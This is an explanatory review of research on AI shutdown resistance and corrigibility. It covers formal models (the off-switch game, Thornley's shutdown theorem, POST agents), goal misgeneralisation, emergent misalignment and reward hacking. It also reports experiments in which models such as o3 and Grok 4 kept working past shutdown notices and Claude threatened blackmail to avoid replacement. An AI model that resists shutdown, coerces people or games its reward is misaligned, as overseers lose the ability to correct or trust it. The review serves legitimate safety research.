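Ordinary AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it can never learn from its own death. Suppose an agent thinks its environment is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% risk of death at every step. After surviving 10 steps, it gives the risky environment a probability of about 26%, and after 50 steps only about 0.5%, even if the environment really is risky. An agent that estimates a lower risk of shutdown expects to gain less from preventing it, so a long-lived AIXI might take fewer precautions. However, it would learn nothing about dangers it had always avoided, so it could still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it.

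Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could act as a tripwire. A machine that preferred death would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of continuing to improve itself. They acknowledge that such a machine would also be dangerous because it could, for example, threaten people until they turned it off. It would also be of little use because, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out, it would shut down immediately if it could.

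A drive to stay on requires that staying on help the machine's goal, and in this design it hurts the goal. If the machine could rewrite its rewards, it would have no reason to make them positive, because it would then live longer, and under its present rewards a longer life is worse than death. But this assumes that the machine judges the change by its present rewards, and some agents don't.

### Which utility function judges a change

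Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three agents that can change their own utility functions. The agents differ in how they calculate the value of the future:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Whose later choices it expects | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Its present or changed self's | Seeks changes that make it easier to satisfy |
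| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present self's | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | Its changed self's | Makes only harmless changes |

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose the agent discounts the future as before and normally earns an average of 0.5 per step. After the change, it would have no reason to play well and would earn only 0.05 by the original measure.

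The hedonistic agent values the change at 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 and ordinary play at 5, so it types the command. The ignorant agent expects to play just as well after the change, so it values both options at 5 and may or may not type the command. The realistic agent predicts that it would play badly after the change. It scores both options with its current utility function, which gives 0.5 for the change and 5 for ordinary play, so it doesn't type the command.

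Hibbard (2011) had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent similar to the realistic one will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when it expects a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and prove that a realistic agent's modifications will be harmless by its original standard, even if it chooses arbitrarily between options it rates equally.

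Omohundro's argument for goal preservation therefore applies only to an agent that can predict the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goal. The ignorant agent fails the first condition, and the hedonistic agent fails the second. Both can be highly intelligent in other respects. Everitt and colleagues warn that designers could build a hedonistic agent by accident, because the aim in reinforcement learning is often to maximise the utility an agent receives at each step.

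The hedonistic agent's behaviour after typing the command is harder to predict. It might not care whether anyone shut it down, or it might care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score. Everitt and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

Of the three, only the realistic agent has reason to keep its own design. If many agents of all three kinds ran for a long time with the power to change themselves, most of those still pursuing their original goals would probably be realistic ones. But a realistic agent with a badly written utility function will resist correction, and it may avoid learning better values if learning would change that function. The theorem also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating, such as altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

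### Deferring to a person who knows more

A realistic agent resists correction because it treats its utility function as the right one. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that aims to do what is best for a particular person but is unsure what that is. The robot has a plan worth *U* to the person. It can carry out the plan at once, disabling its off switch if necessary; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or describe the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

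Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −8. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If the robot waits, a person who knows what they want will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore leaves its off switch working.

For a rational person, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

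Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0)}

The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. In the example these are 6 and 3.2, so Δ is 3.2, the smaller of the two. Δ is never negative because the robot learns from the person's decision whether the plan is good, and free information never makes an ideal agent worse off.

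This works only if whether the robot is switched off depends on the plan's value. If lightning were equally likely to turn the robot off whatever the plan was worth, waiting would yield only some fraction of 2.8, and the robot would do better to protect itself from the lightning.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the right decision with probability *q*, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 6q − 3.2(1 − q), which is more than 2.8 only if *q* is above about 65%. If the robot were 95% sure the plan was good, the person would have to be right about 96% of the time. If the robot were certain, it would gain nothing by waiting, and any chance of a mistake would be a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

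They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of permission rises as the plan improves, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the person's good judgement. The second is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled it for no reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

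Designers might try to keep the robot deferential by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot less useful, more so when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that in their model the person is the robot's only source of information. If it had others, the robot might disable the switch, get the information it needed elsewhere and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies what happens when the robot and the person don't see everything. For example, a robot that knew a bridge was safe might not wait for permission from someone who thought it was about to collapse.

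In this design, an attempt to shut the robot down is evidence that staying on would not serve its goal. The robot has no reason to make itself falsely certain, because it would then make worse decisions by its own standard. But genuine learning also reduces uncertainty, so a robot that knew a person very well might stop deferring to them even if its goal stayed the same.

### A button that the agent can influence

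In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks what an agent will do if it can affect the chance that someone presses its shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press, not what happens after the button is or isn't pressed.

Suppose an agent's shutdown button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. If the agent values staying on at 10 and shutdown at 4, trying to prevent a press has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, compared with 7 for leaving the button alone and 4.6 for trying to cause a press, so the agent would try to prevent one. If it valued shutdown at 12 instead, the three expected values would be 10.2, 11 and 11.8, and the agent would try to cause a press.

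Thornley proves that this holds for any agent that prefers one outcome to the other and meets six assumptions, which Thorstad sets out:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
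- It plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to influence the button.

The theorem doesn't require a utility function, so it covers more than expected utility maximisers. Two further theorems suggest that an agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed, and that a patient agent will make sacrifices now to influence whether it is pressed later.

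*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier proposal to make an agent indifferent to shutdown by adding a correcting term to its utility, so that shutting down is always worth as much as staying on. In the example, the term would start at 6, making all three options worth 10. The agent would then not interfere if doing so reduced its utility even slightly. However, it would also have no reason to repair a broken button.

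Thorstad objects to the last of the six assumptions. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to stay on and still dislike preventing a shutdown that someone had requested. Thornley answers that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike manipulating its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this dislike only if the agent were otherwise inclined to ignore people's wishes, which the theorem doesn't establish. He is right about the theorem, but an agent that cared only about coffee or chess would have no such dislike, so designers would have to give it one.

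### No preference about how long it runs

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), is to give agents incomplete preferences by training them to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. Such an agent prefers more work to less if it will run for an hour in both cases, but it has no preference between running for one hour and running for two, however much it would achieve in the second hour.

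An agent usually can't be sure how long it will run. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a rule he calls Neutrality+. Under this rule, an agent compares two plans that could run for the same possible lengths of time by adding up each plan's expected utility for each length, ignoring how likely each length is.

Suppose a run is equally likely to be short or long, and an agent that simply works gets a utility of 4 in a short run and 10 in a long one. If it first spends effort jamming the shutdown button, it gets only 3 or 9, but the chance of a long run rises to 95%. An ordinary expected utility maximiser jams the button, because 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 9 = 8.7 is more than 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. The neutral agent doesn't weight the two run lengths by their probabilities, so it compares 3 + 9 = 12 with 4 + 10 = 14 and works without jamming the button.

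This removes the advantage of running longer from the agent's calculation but doesn't make the agent protect the button. If dismantling part of the button supplied useful metal, so that the agent achieved 5 in a short run and 11 in a long one, the neutral agent would dismantle it.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game. In the paper, an AI receives a person's preferences and can block or cause its own shutdown. One of the paper's conditions is that preferences about shutdown and preferences about everything else should not depend on each other.

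In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues (2025) first tested a training method for POST on simple agents that collected coins on a grid. Cullen and colleagues extended the tests to deep reinforcement learning and language models. In one of their grids, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before it shuts down. If it first steps on a button that delays shutdown, it can reach a coin worth 4 instead. The ideal POST agent presses the button half the time and always takes the most valuable coin it can reach in the time it has.

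The agent plays each grid many times, and collecting a coin of value *c* in round *i* brings a reward of

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen the same length, *k* is the number of lengths it can choose from, and *m* is the most coins it could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ is 0.9 in the grid experiments. If the agent has chosen the long run twice, then in the third run the formula multiplies the reward by 0.9 for another long run and by about 1.11 for a short one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate, and its best policy is to choose at random. Dividing by *m* means that a long run earns no extra reward just because it offers more coins.

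Cullen and colleagues tested the agents on 200 grids the agents had not seen in training. The agents scored about 0.75 for usefulness, the share of available coins they collected given the length of their run. This was 11% or 18% higher than ordinary agents scored, depending on the training algorithm. They scored about 0.76 for neutrality, which measures how randomly they chose between run lengths. An agent that chose one of two lengths 79% of the time would score about the same, so these agents were still some way from indifferent to length. The language model scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality, but it only had to choose one of five described actions.

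A later account of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes a harder test, in which language models could pay to influence when they shut down. Training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from more than half to almost none. These results are encouraging because the models had not trained on such choices. The training only partly worked, though, because a neutral agent would never pay.

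Thorstad criticises how the experiments define usefulness. In the example grid, an ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 4. A perfectly neutral agent collects 3 on average, yet gets the highest possible score for usefulness because it takes the best coin for each length. If the second coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral agent only 51. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because they will be richer that way whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

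Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would better match the ordinary idea of usefulness, but an agent that maximised them would prefer longer runs and might resist shutdown. The safeguard therefore works partly by giving up some performance. This loss matters less when the owners can decide how long the agent should run. It could be serious for a machine that must look after itself far from people, if its designers count accidental destruction as a kind of shutdown.

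A neutral agent has no reason to spend resources on making itself care about running longer, because the change would not help it achieve more in a run of any given length. If Thornley's reply to the money-pump arguments is right, the wish to avoid waste gives it no reason either. But it might not resist the change if someone else made it, and it might build helpers that aren't neutral.

### Short horizons and missing paths

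Designers could instead make an agent care only about the near future, so that a later shutdown makes almost no difference to its goal. Suppose staying on would gain an agent 5 units ten steps from now. If it values each step at 99% of the one before, it will give up to 4.5 units now to stay on. At 90% it will give up about 1.7, and at 50% only about 0.005. Thornley describes this as a trade-off between patience and the ability to shut an agent down, because an impatient agent also neglects useful work that is slow to produce results.

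Cullen and colleagues also mention a proposal to give an agent a time-bounded utility function, so that it prefers to shut down after a certain period. An agent that cared only about work completed by five o'clock would have no reason to prevent a shutdown at six. It would still have the usual reasons to resist a shutdown at noon, and it would ignore any damage that its work caused after five.

By its own standard, this agent would gain nothing by changing itself to care about tomorrow. It would also have no reason to resist if someone else made that change after five. Its developers might well want to make the change, since a more patient agent could take on longer projects.

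A causal diagram can help designers check whether a feature such as a short horizon removes an incentive. *Human Control* (2023) represents shutdown as a chain of arrows, each showing that one thing can affect the next. The AI's first decision affects the person's request, which affects the AI's decision whether to obey. That decision affects whether the AI and any helpers it has created shut down, which affects how well things go for the person.

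A designer can look for an incentive by tracing the arrows in a causal diagram from the AI's first decision, through the person's request, to the AI's objective. If there is no such path, the AI can't gain anything by influencing the request. If there is one, the AI may have an incentive, but its size and direction depend on the probabilities and payoffs involved. In the off-switch game, for example, the path exists, but the robot does better by letting the person decide freely, because manipulating them would make their decision less informative.

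The choice of learning algorithm can also remove one way that a robot might learn to avoid interruption. Suppose people often stop a robot near a staircase. The SARSA algorithm estimates the value of an action partly from what the robot actually does next, so the robot may learn to avoid staircases. Q-learning instead uses the best action the robot could take next, so the interruptions need not lower its estimate. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that methods like Q-learning can learn the best policy as if nobody had interfered, provided that interruptions are not too frequent. A more capable robot that could predict people's behaviour might still work out that interruptions slowed it down.

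The test can give the wrong answer if the diagram leaves out a path. The designers of the agent that cares only about work completed by five might see no path from a shutdown at six to its goal. But if people started moving its files at four to prepare for the shutdown, the agent would have a reason to stop them from planning it.

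## How training turns an objective into learned goals

The formal agents that defer to people or ignore how long they run have exactly the goals their designers wrote down. Engineers can't write a goal into a neural network this way. They choose an architecture and an objective, and a training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, until the network scores well on the objective. Engineers can't tell from either choice what the trained network will pursue. The same architecture can play chess to win or to lose, depending on its parameters. The objective scores only a network's behaviour during training, when networks with different goals may behave identically.

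### From reward to behaviour

Suppose a network controls a character in a video game, and its designers set a reward for touching a coin. In each situation the network gives every possible move a probability, and the character makes one of the moves. After the game, the algorithm changes the network's parameters, θ. In a simple version of a common method, policy gradient training, the change for each move is

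Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to move *a* in situation *s*, R is the reward for the game, and α sets the size of the change. The last term is the direction of change that makes the move more probable. If the character reached the coin, every move it made becomes a little more probable in similar situations, and if R is zero, the network doesn't change.

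The reward is a number in the training software, and the network doesn't have to observe or represent it. Training might still produce a network that pursues reward, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose the network uses only two cues. One is whether a move goes right, which has a strength of 1. The other is whether it goes towards the coin, which has a strength of 0.5 because the coin is small and hard to see. The network multiplies each cue's strength by a weight, w₁ for the first and w₂ for the second, then adds the results and favours the move with the higher score. In every training level the coin is on the right, so moving right scores w₁ + 0.5w₂ and moving left scores 0.

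A network with weights of 4 and 0 responds only to direction, and one with weights of 0 and 8 responds only to the coin. Both give moving right a score of 4 and choose every move in training with the same probability, so no one could tell them apart from a record of their training games. The objective determines how the network behaves in training, but not which of the two goals it learns.

Training that starts from weights of zero does not end at either pair. Each update changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its cue, so by the time moving right scores 4, the weights are 3.2 for direction and 1.6 for the coin. If someone then puts the coin on the left, moving right scores 3.2 and moving left scores 0.8. The network usually moves right, away from the coin, because direction was the easier cue to learn from.

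Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well in training but produce different behaviour elsewhere. Which one training reaches depends partly on chance and partly on *inductive biases*, the tendencies of the network and its training method to favour some kinds of solution over others.

### The coin at the end of the level

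*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In the game CoinRun, a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

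An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so a success rate means little without a comparison. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done better only because of its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of simply moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues let an agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going. Yet its *critic*, the part that estimates how good each situation is, gave the highest values to standing beside the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on those values. Two parts of one system had therefore learned different substitutes for the same reward, so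 even inspecting the system's internals could suggest two different goals.

Putting the coin in random places in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it. In those levels, running right no longer always led to the coin, so training could favour pursuing the coin over running right. Designers can add such levels only for differences they think of in advance, and they can't include every future situation.

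### When a means becomes a habit

Another of these experiments bears more directly on instrumental goals. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which required a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

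Shah and colleagues found something similar in an agent that collected apples for reward while monsters chased it. The agent could also pick up shields that destroyed the monsters. During training, each game lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields and missed apples. Agents trained on 100-step games didn't have this problem.

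Training can make a system pursue something that was useful during training even where it no longer helps. An ideal optimiser would stop collecting keys once it had enough. If training had this effect with computing power or continued operation, a system might seek them without having worked out that they help, and might keep seeking them after they stopped helping. These experiments show the effect only for keys and shields in small games.

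Shah and colleagues also use "goal" loosely, counting a system as having one if its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, whether or not it represents that task internally. The key collector could therefore have a goal in this sense without being an optimiser as Hubinger and colleagues define one.

Language models can also generalise in unintended ways. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which the model asked for two unknown values and then evaluated an expression. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, although its instructions said to answer once it knew all the values. The examples were equally consistent with asking only for missing values and with always asking a question before answering.

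Later work found much broader effects from *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The examples researchers have used include harmful advice, cheating to obtain reward and even unpopular tastes in art, according to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026). The resulting behaviour is coherent and persistent rather than a scatter of errors, which *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to the model's character, a hidden variable that affects its answers on many subjects. Unlike in the coin example, the training examples were themselves bad, but the developers hadn't taught the model to behave badly on other subjects.

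### What training selects

Researchers disagree about which goals training will produce in more capable systems. The most direct prediction is that they will pursue reward itself. The main argument for this, given in *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), is that a system that cares about anything else will sometimes score lower in training than one obsessed with its score, and training will then change the lower-scoring system.

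A model might train on 10,000 programming tasks. Honest work scores highest on 9,900 of them, but on the other 100, code that passes the tests without solving the problem scores higher. A model that wants to help its users loses points on those 100 tasks, so training pushes it towards cheating on them. It could end up cheating because it wants reward or because it has learned to treat this kind of task as an exception, and its scores would be the same in either case.

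Alex Turner, who led the work on optimal policies and power, rejected the prediction in a 2022 essay published under the name TurnTrout, arguing that reward is not the optimisation target. He compares training to a chisel that cuts habits of thought into a network. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations the robot was running at the time, which were probably about rubbish. The robot may later realise that the button causes the reward, but it still has no reason to seize the button, because its training didn't strengthen thoughts about getting reward.

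Turner agrees that training selects systems that get a lot of reward, but argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a game, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet few people make it their main aim. Turner also expects an intelligent robot to avoid pressing its reward button, since doing so could make it stop caring about rubbish. This is the usual argument that agents will preserve their goals, so his case against reward-seeking partly relies on instrumental convergence.

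Another of Shah and colleagues' experiments gives Turner some support. They trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert it could follow. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept losing reward, even though it could observe its own past rewards. But that agent had never learned from text what reward is. A language model has learned about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner conceded in 2025 that he had overlooked this difference.

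*Superintelligence’s goals are likely to be random* predicts instead that a very capable system's final goal could be almost anything. Suppose such a system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and can predict that training will change it if it scores badly. It will then try to score well now so that it can make paperclips later. A system with the goal of making postage stamps will do the same. Because both systems take the same actions and earn the same reward, training does not favour either goal.

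This argument works only if the system has a goal that extends beyond training and knows enough about training to protect that goal. A system might acquire decent goals before it reached that point. The post replies that training could keep rebuilding the system as it became more capable, without preserving its earlier goals. But the argument also assumes that the goal makes no difference to the score. A system whose goal is to make paperclips has to work out each time why it should do well on a mathematics problem, while a system that simply tries to solve the problem can skip that step. If the extra reasoning led to even slightly worse answers, training would favour the simpler system.

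Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sets the three predictions side by side in its *behavioural selection model*. The idea is that training strengthens whatever patterns inside a system cause behaviour that gets those same patterns reinforced. All three kinds of system can meet this condition, for different reasons:

| What the system pursues | Why it scores well in training | What it might do after training |
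|---|---|---|
| Reward | It does whatever it expects to score highest | Act as if someone were still scoring it, or lose interest in the task |
| Whatever its separate habits aim at | Each habit earned reward in similar situations | Carry on in familiar situations and be less predictable in new ones |
| A distant goal of its own | It expects a low score to change its goal | Stop cooperating if that would serve its goal |

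In situations where the three would behave alike, developers can't tell from the scores which one they have. To find out, they need evidence about which patterns a network learns most easily, or tests in situations where the three would behave differently.

Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in a hypothetical AI that could automate research engineering. Their estimates were 50%, 5% and 20% for reward itself, and 50%, 80% and 50% for goals that merely correlated with reward in training, including instrumental goals. The percentages can add up to more than 100% because a system can have several goals. All three gave at least 80% to the system pursuing different goals in different circumstances, such as obeying its written rules when they clearly apply and otherwise doing whatever scores well. These are guesses, and the large differences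 between them show that the available evidence leaves much unsettled.

### Counting goals and preferring simple ones

The prediction of random goals rests on a counting argument. Many goals besides the one the developers intended are compatible with good scores, so a trained system probably has one of those instead. Krakovna and Kramár reasoned similarly about shutdown when they treated every reward function that fitted the training as equally likely.

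Critics such as Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that counting in this way would also imply that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and training covers 900 of them. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer the remaining 100. If all of them were equally likely, the network would average 50% on those questions. Real networks often do much better than chance on new questions of the same kind, so training evidently favours some of the solutions that fit the training data over others.

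One reply is that training favours simple solutions, and the intended goal may not be simple. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability. If 1,000 rival goals each need 12 more bits than the intended one, the intended goal has a probability of about 80%. If the rivals each need only 5 more bits, that probability falls to about 3%. The number of rivals is the same in both cases, so it can't by itself determine how likely the intended goal is.

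Nobody knows how to measure these lengths for a real network. In CoinRun, running right was evidently easier to learn than finding the coin. A language model already has a detailed concept of what people want, so a goal based on that concept might be easy to learn, but a goal based on what earns approval may be just as easy. Kokotajlo says that predicting which goals a network will learn most easily is more an art than a science. The objection defeats the argument that the learned goal will be bad because most possible goals are bad, but it doesn't show that the learned goal will be good.

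### Whether survival drives need natural selection

Researchers also disagree about what kind of selection produces a drive to survive. Like LeCun and Zador, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* that the wish to dominate comes from natural selection, not intelligence. He suggests that a designed system could be more like the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip, which cheerfully cook themselves for people to eat. Russell's reply to LeCun also applies to Pinker's argument.

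In *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, Eric Drexler contrasts what evolution and machine learning select for. Evolution selects whole organisms, which must stay alive to reproduce, so every animal ability developed in the service of survival and reproduction. Machine learning selects parameters, architectures, training methods and data for task performance, which doesn't reward a particular system for continuing to exist. He expects that, by default, the resulting systems will apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task and have no lasting project of their own.

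Drexler points out that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to try to play often, or at all. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, has a utility function that counts every future win. If developers reward each game separately, training does little to make a network seek another game. This difference may shrink as developers train systems on tasks that last for weeks, because staying in operation then helps a system earn the reward.

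Drexler accepts the arguments for instrumental convergence as "correct given their conditions". The main condition is that a system acts on final goals and doesn't merely reason about them. He grants that reinforcement learning, imitation of people or deliberate design could produce such a system. But he claims that developers can also build very capable systems that don't meet this condition, for example by using separate models for planning, evaluation and action while people make the decisions. One such design would refute the claim that capable AI must be dangerous, but predicting what developers will build requires knowing which designs sell.

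The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks thinks competition will largely decide which goals AI systems learn. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies build different systems, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

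Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. Lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by rivals without planning to spread their own genes. A company whose AI has the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than a competitor whose AI must never break the law, and may win customers from that competitor. Hendrycks grants that evolution sometimes produces cooperation and that worldwide coordination could prevent the competition.

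In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but call them a minimal definition. Development differs from evolution in the wild because engineers make large, deliberate changes, borrow ideas from rivals and, above all, choose which systems to copy. They compare this to breeding farm animals, which is competitive but often selects for docility.

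The two sides disagree about how well the people choosing AI systems can detect a trait, which can decide whether it spreads. Suppose 1% of AI copies follow the looser rule about breaking the law, and these copies multiply 10% faster than the rest in each generation. They become the majority after 49 generations. If inspectors find and remove 10% of them in each generation, their relative growth is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so they slowly die out. If inspectors find and remove only 5%, it is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and they become the majority after 105 generations. Lewontin's conditions hold in all three cases, so the different outcomes come from the detection rate. Hendrycks points out that a system can spread by only appearing useful.

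Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which superintelligent systems "go feral" and copy themselves without human supervision. Selection could then favour systems that resist being switched off. In Human Progress, Boudry says he and Pinker both concede that a truly Darwinian contest between such systems would change their view.

*The Selfish Machine* leaves instrumental convergence aside, but Boudry criticises it in a later Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He argues that natural selection is a proven way to produce selfish creatures, while instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. He wants designers to give every AI goals that apply only while it is running and remain subject to further instructions, perhaps with a rule that sets its reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

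His rule about shutdown is part of the objective, though, and training still has to turn it into a learned goal. If systems never have a chance to resist shutdown during training, one that would accept it and one that would resist it will earn the same reward, just as the two networks did when the coin was always on the right. Designers would have to include such chances in training and notice when the system resisted.

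### Motives learned from human text

Whatever effect selection has on AI systems, language models also learn from humans, who evolved. Developers first train these models to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Predicting what a frightened or ambitious character will do next requires a model of fear and ambition, so the training objective rewards learning these patterns even though no developer asked for them. Bostrom's category of inherited motives, which he illustrated with copied brains, therefore has a counterpart in systems that don't copy a brain.

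Drexler calls this the mimicry channel. He argues that a learned pattern of self-protection differs from an animal's survival drive because it appears only in some contexts and developers can change it. In one test, the language model Claude threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being replaced. Boudry similarly argues that the prompt set up a story of office intrigue and that the model continued it as a human author might. He still sees the test as a reason not to give current agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts, since blackmail does the same harm whether or not the model has a stable wish to survive.

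Text about AI may matter as much as text about people. Kokotajlo cites an experiment in which training a model on documents about reward hacking (getting reward in ways its developers didn't intend) made the model more likely to do it. He suggests that models first learn to imitate many characters, and that later training makes them consistently play one, an AI assistant. Some of that character's goals could come from science fiction, though he leaves open whether reinforcement learning would remove them.

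The distinction between goals that follow from optimisation and goals that resemble human motives is therefore less clear for language models than for the chess robot. A model might resist shutdown because its task is unfinished, or because characters in its training text usually resist, and researchers need special experiments to tell these causes apart. Both can also operate in the same model. If a model picks up a habit of resisting interruption from stories, and developers then reward it for finishing long tasks, training will strengthen the habit whenever it helps the model finish. That reward would remain even if developers removed every story about rebellious robots from the training text.

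## What experiments on current models show

Language models have resisted shutdown in several experiments. The models may have been pursuing a task, imitating characters in their training text or dealing with conflicting instructions. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the task, the story or the instructions, so the most useful experiments change only one of these at a time.

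### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), of the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems, which they fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, a notice warned the model that its next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

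Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction told it to comply even if this interfered with its current task. Its resistance fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over all other instructions.

Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given no indication that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, reached a similar view in 2025 after running a version of the experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro and reading its written reasoning. When Gemini didn't comply at once, it wrote that it needed to finish the problems or avoid losing its unsubmitted answers. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then rewrote the instructions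 to explain how to comply and to make clear that shutdown took priority. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini also complied every time.

Two variations of the experiment help identify the cause. In one, the researchers kept the clearer instructions but told the models that the machine would be wiped and a newer model would replace them. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more, but all three still complied every time. In the other, the researchers restored the original instructions but moved the shutdown to after the task was complete. All three models again complied every time. The earlier formula for the gain from avoiding shutdown predicts this second result, because staying on no longer makes success more likely once the task is complete.

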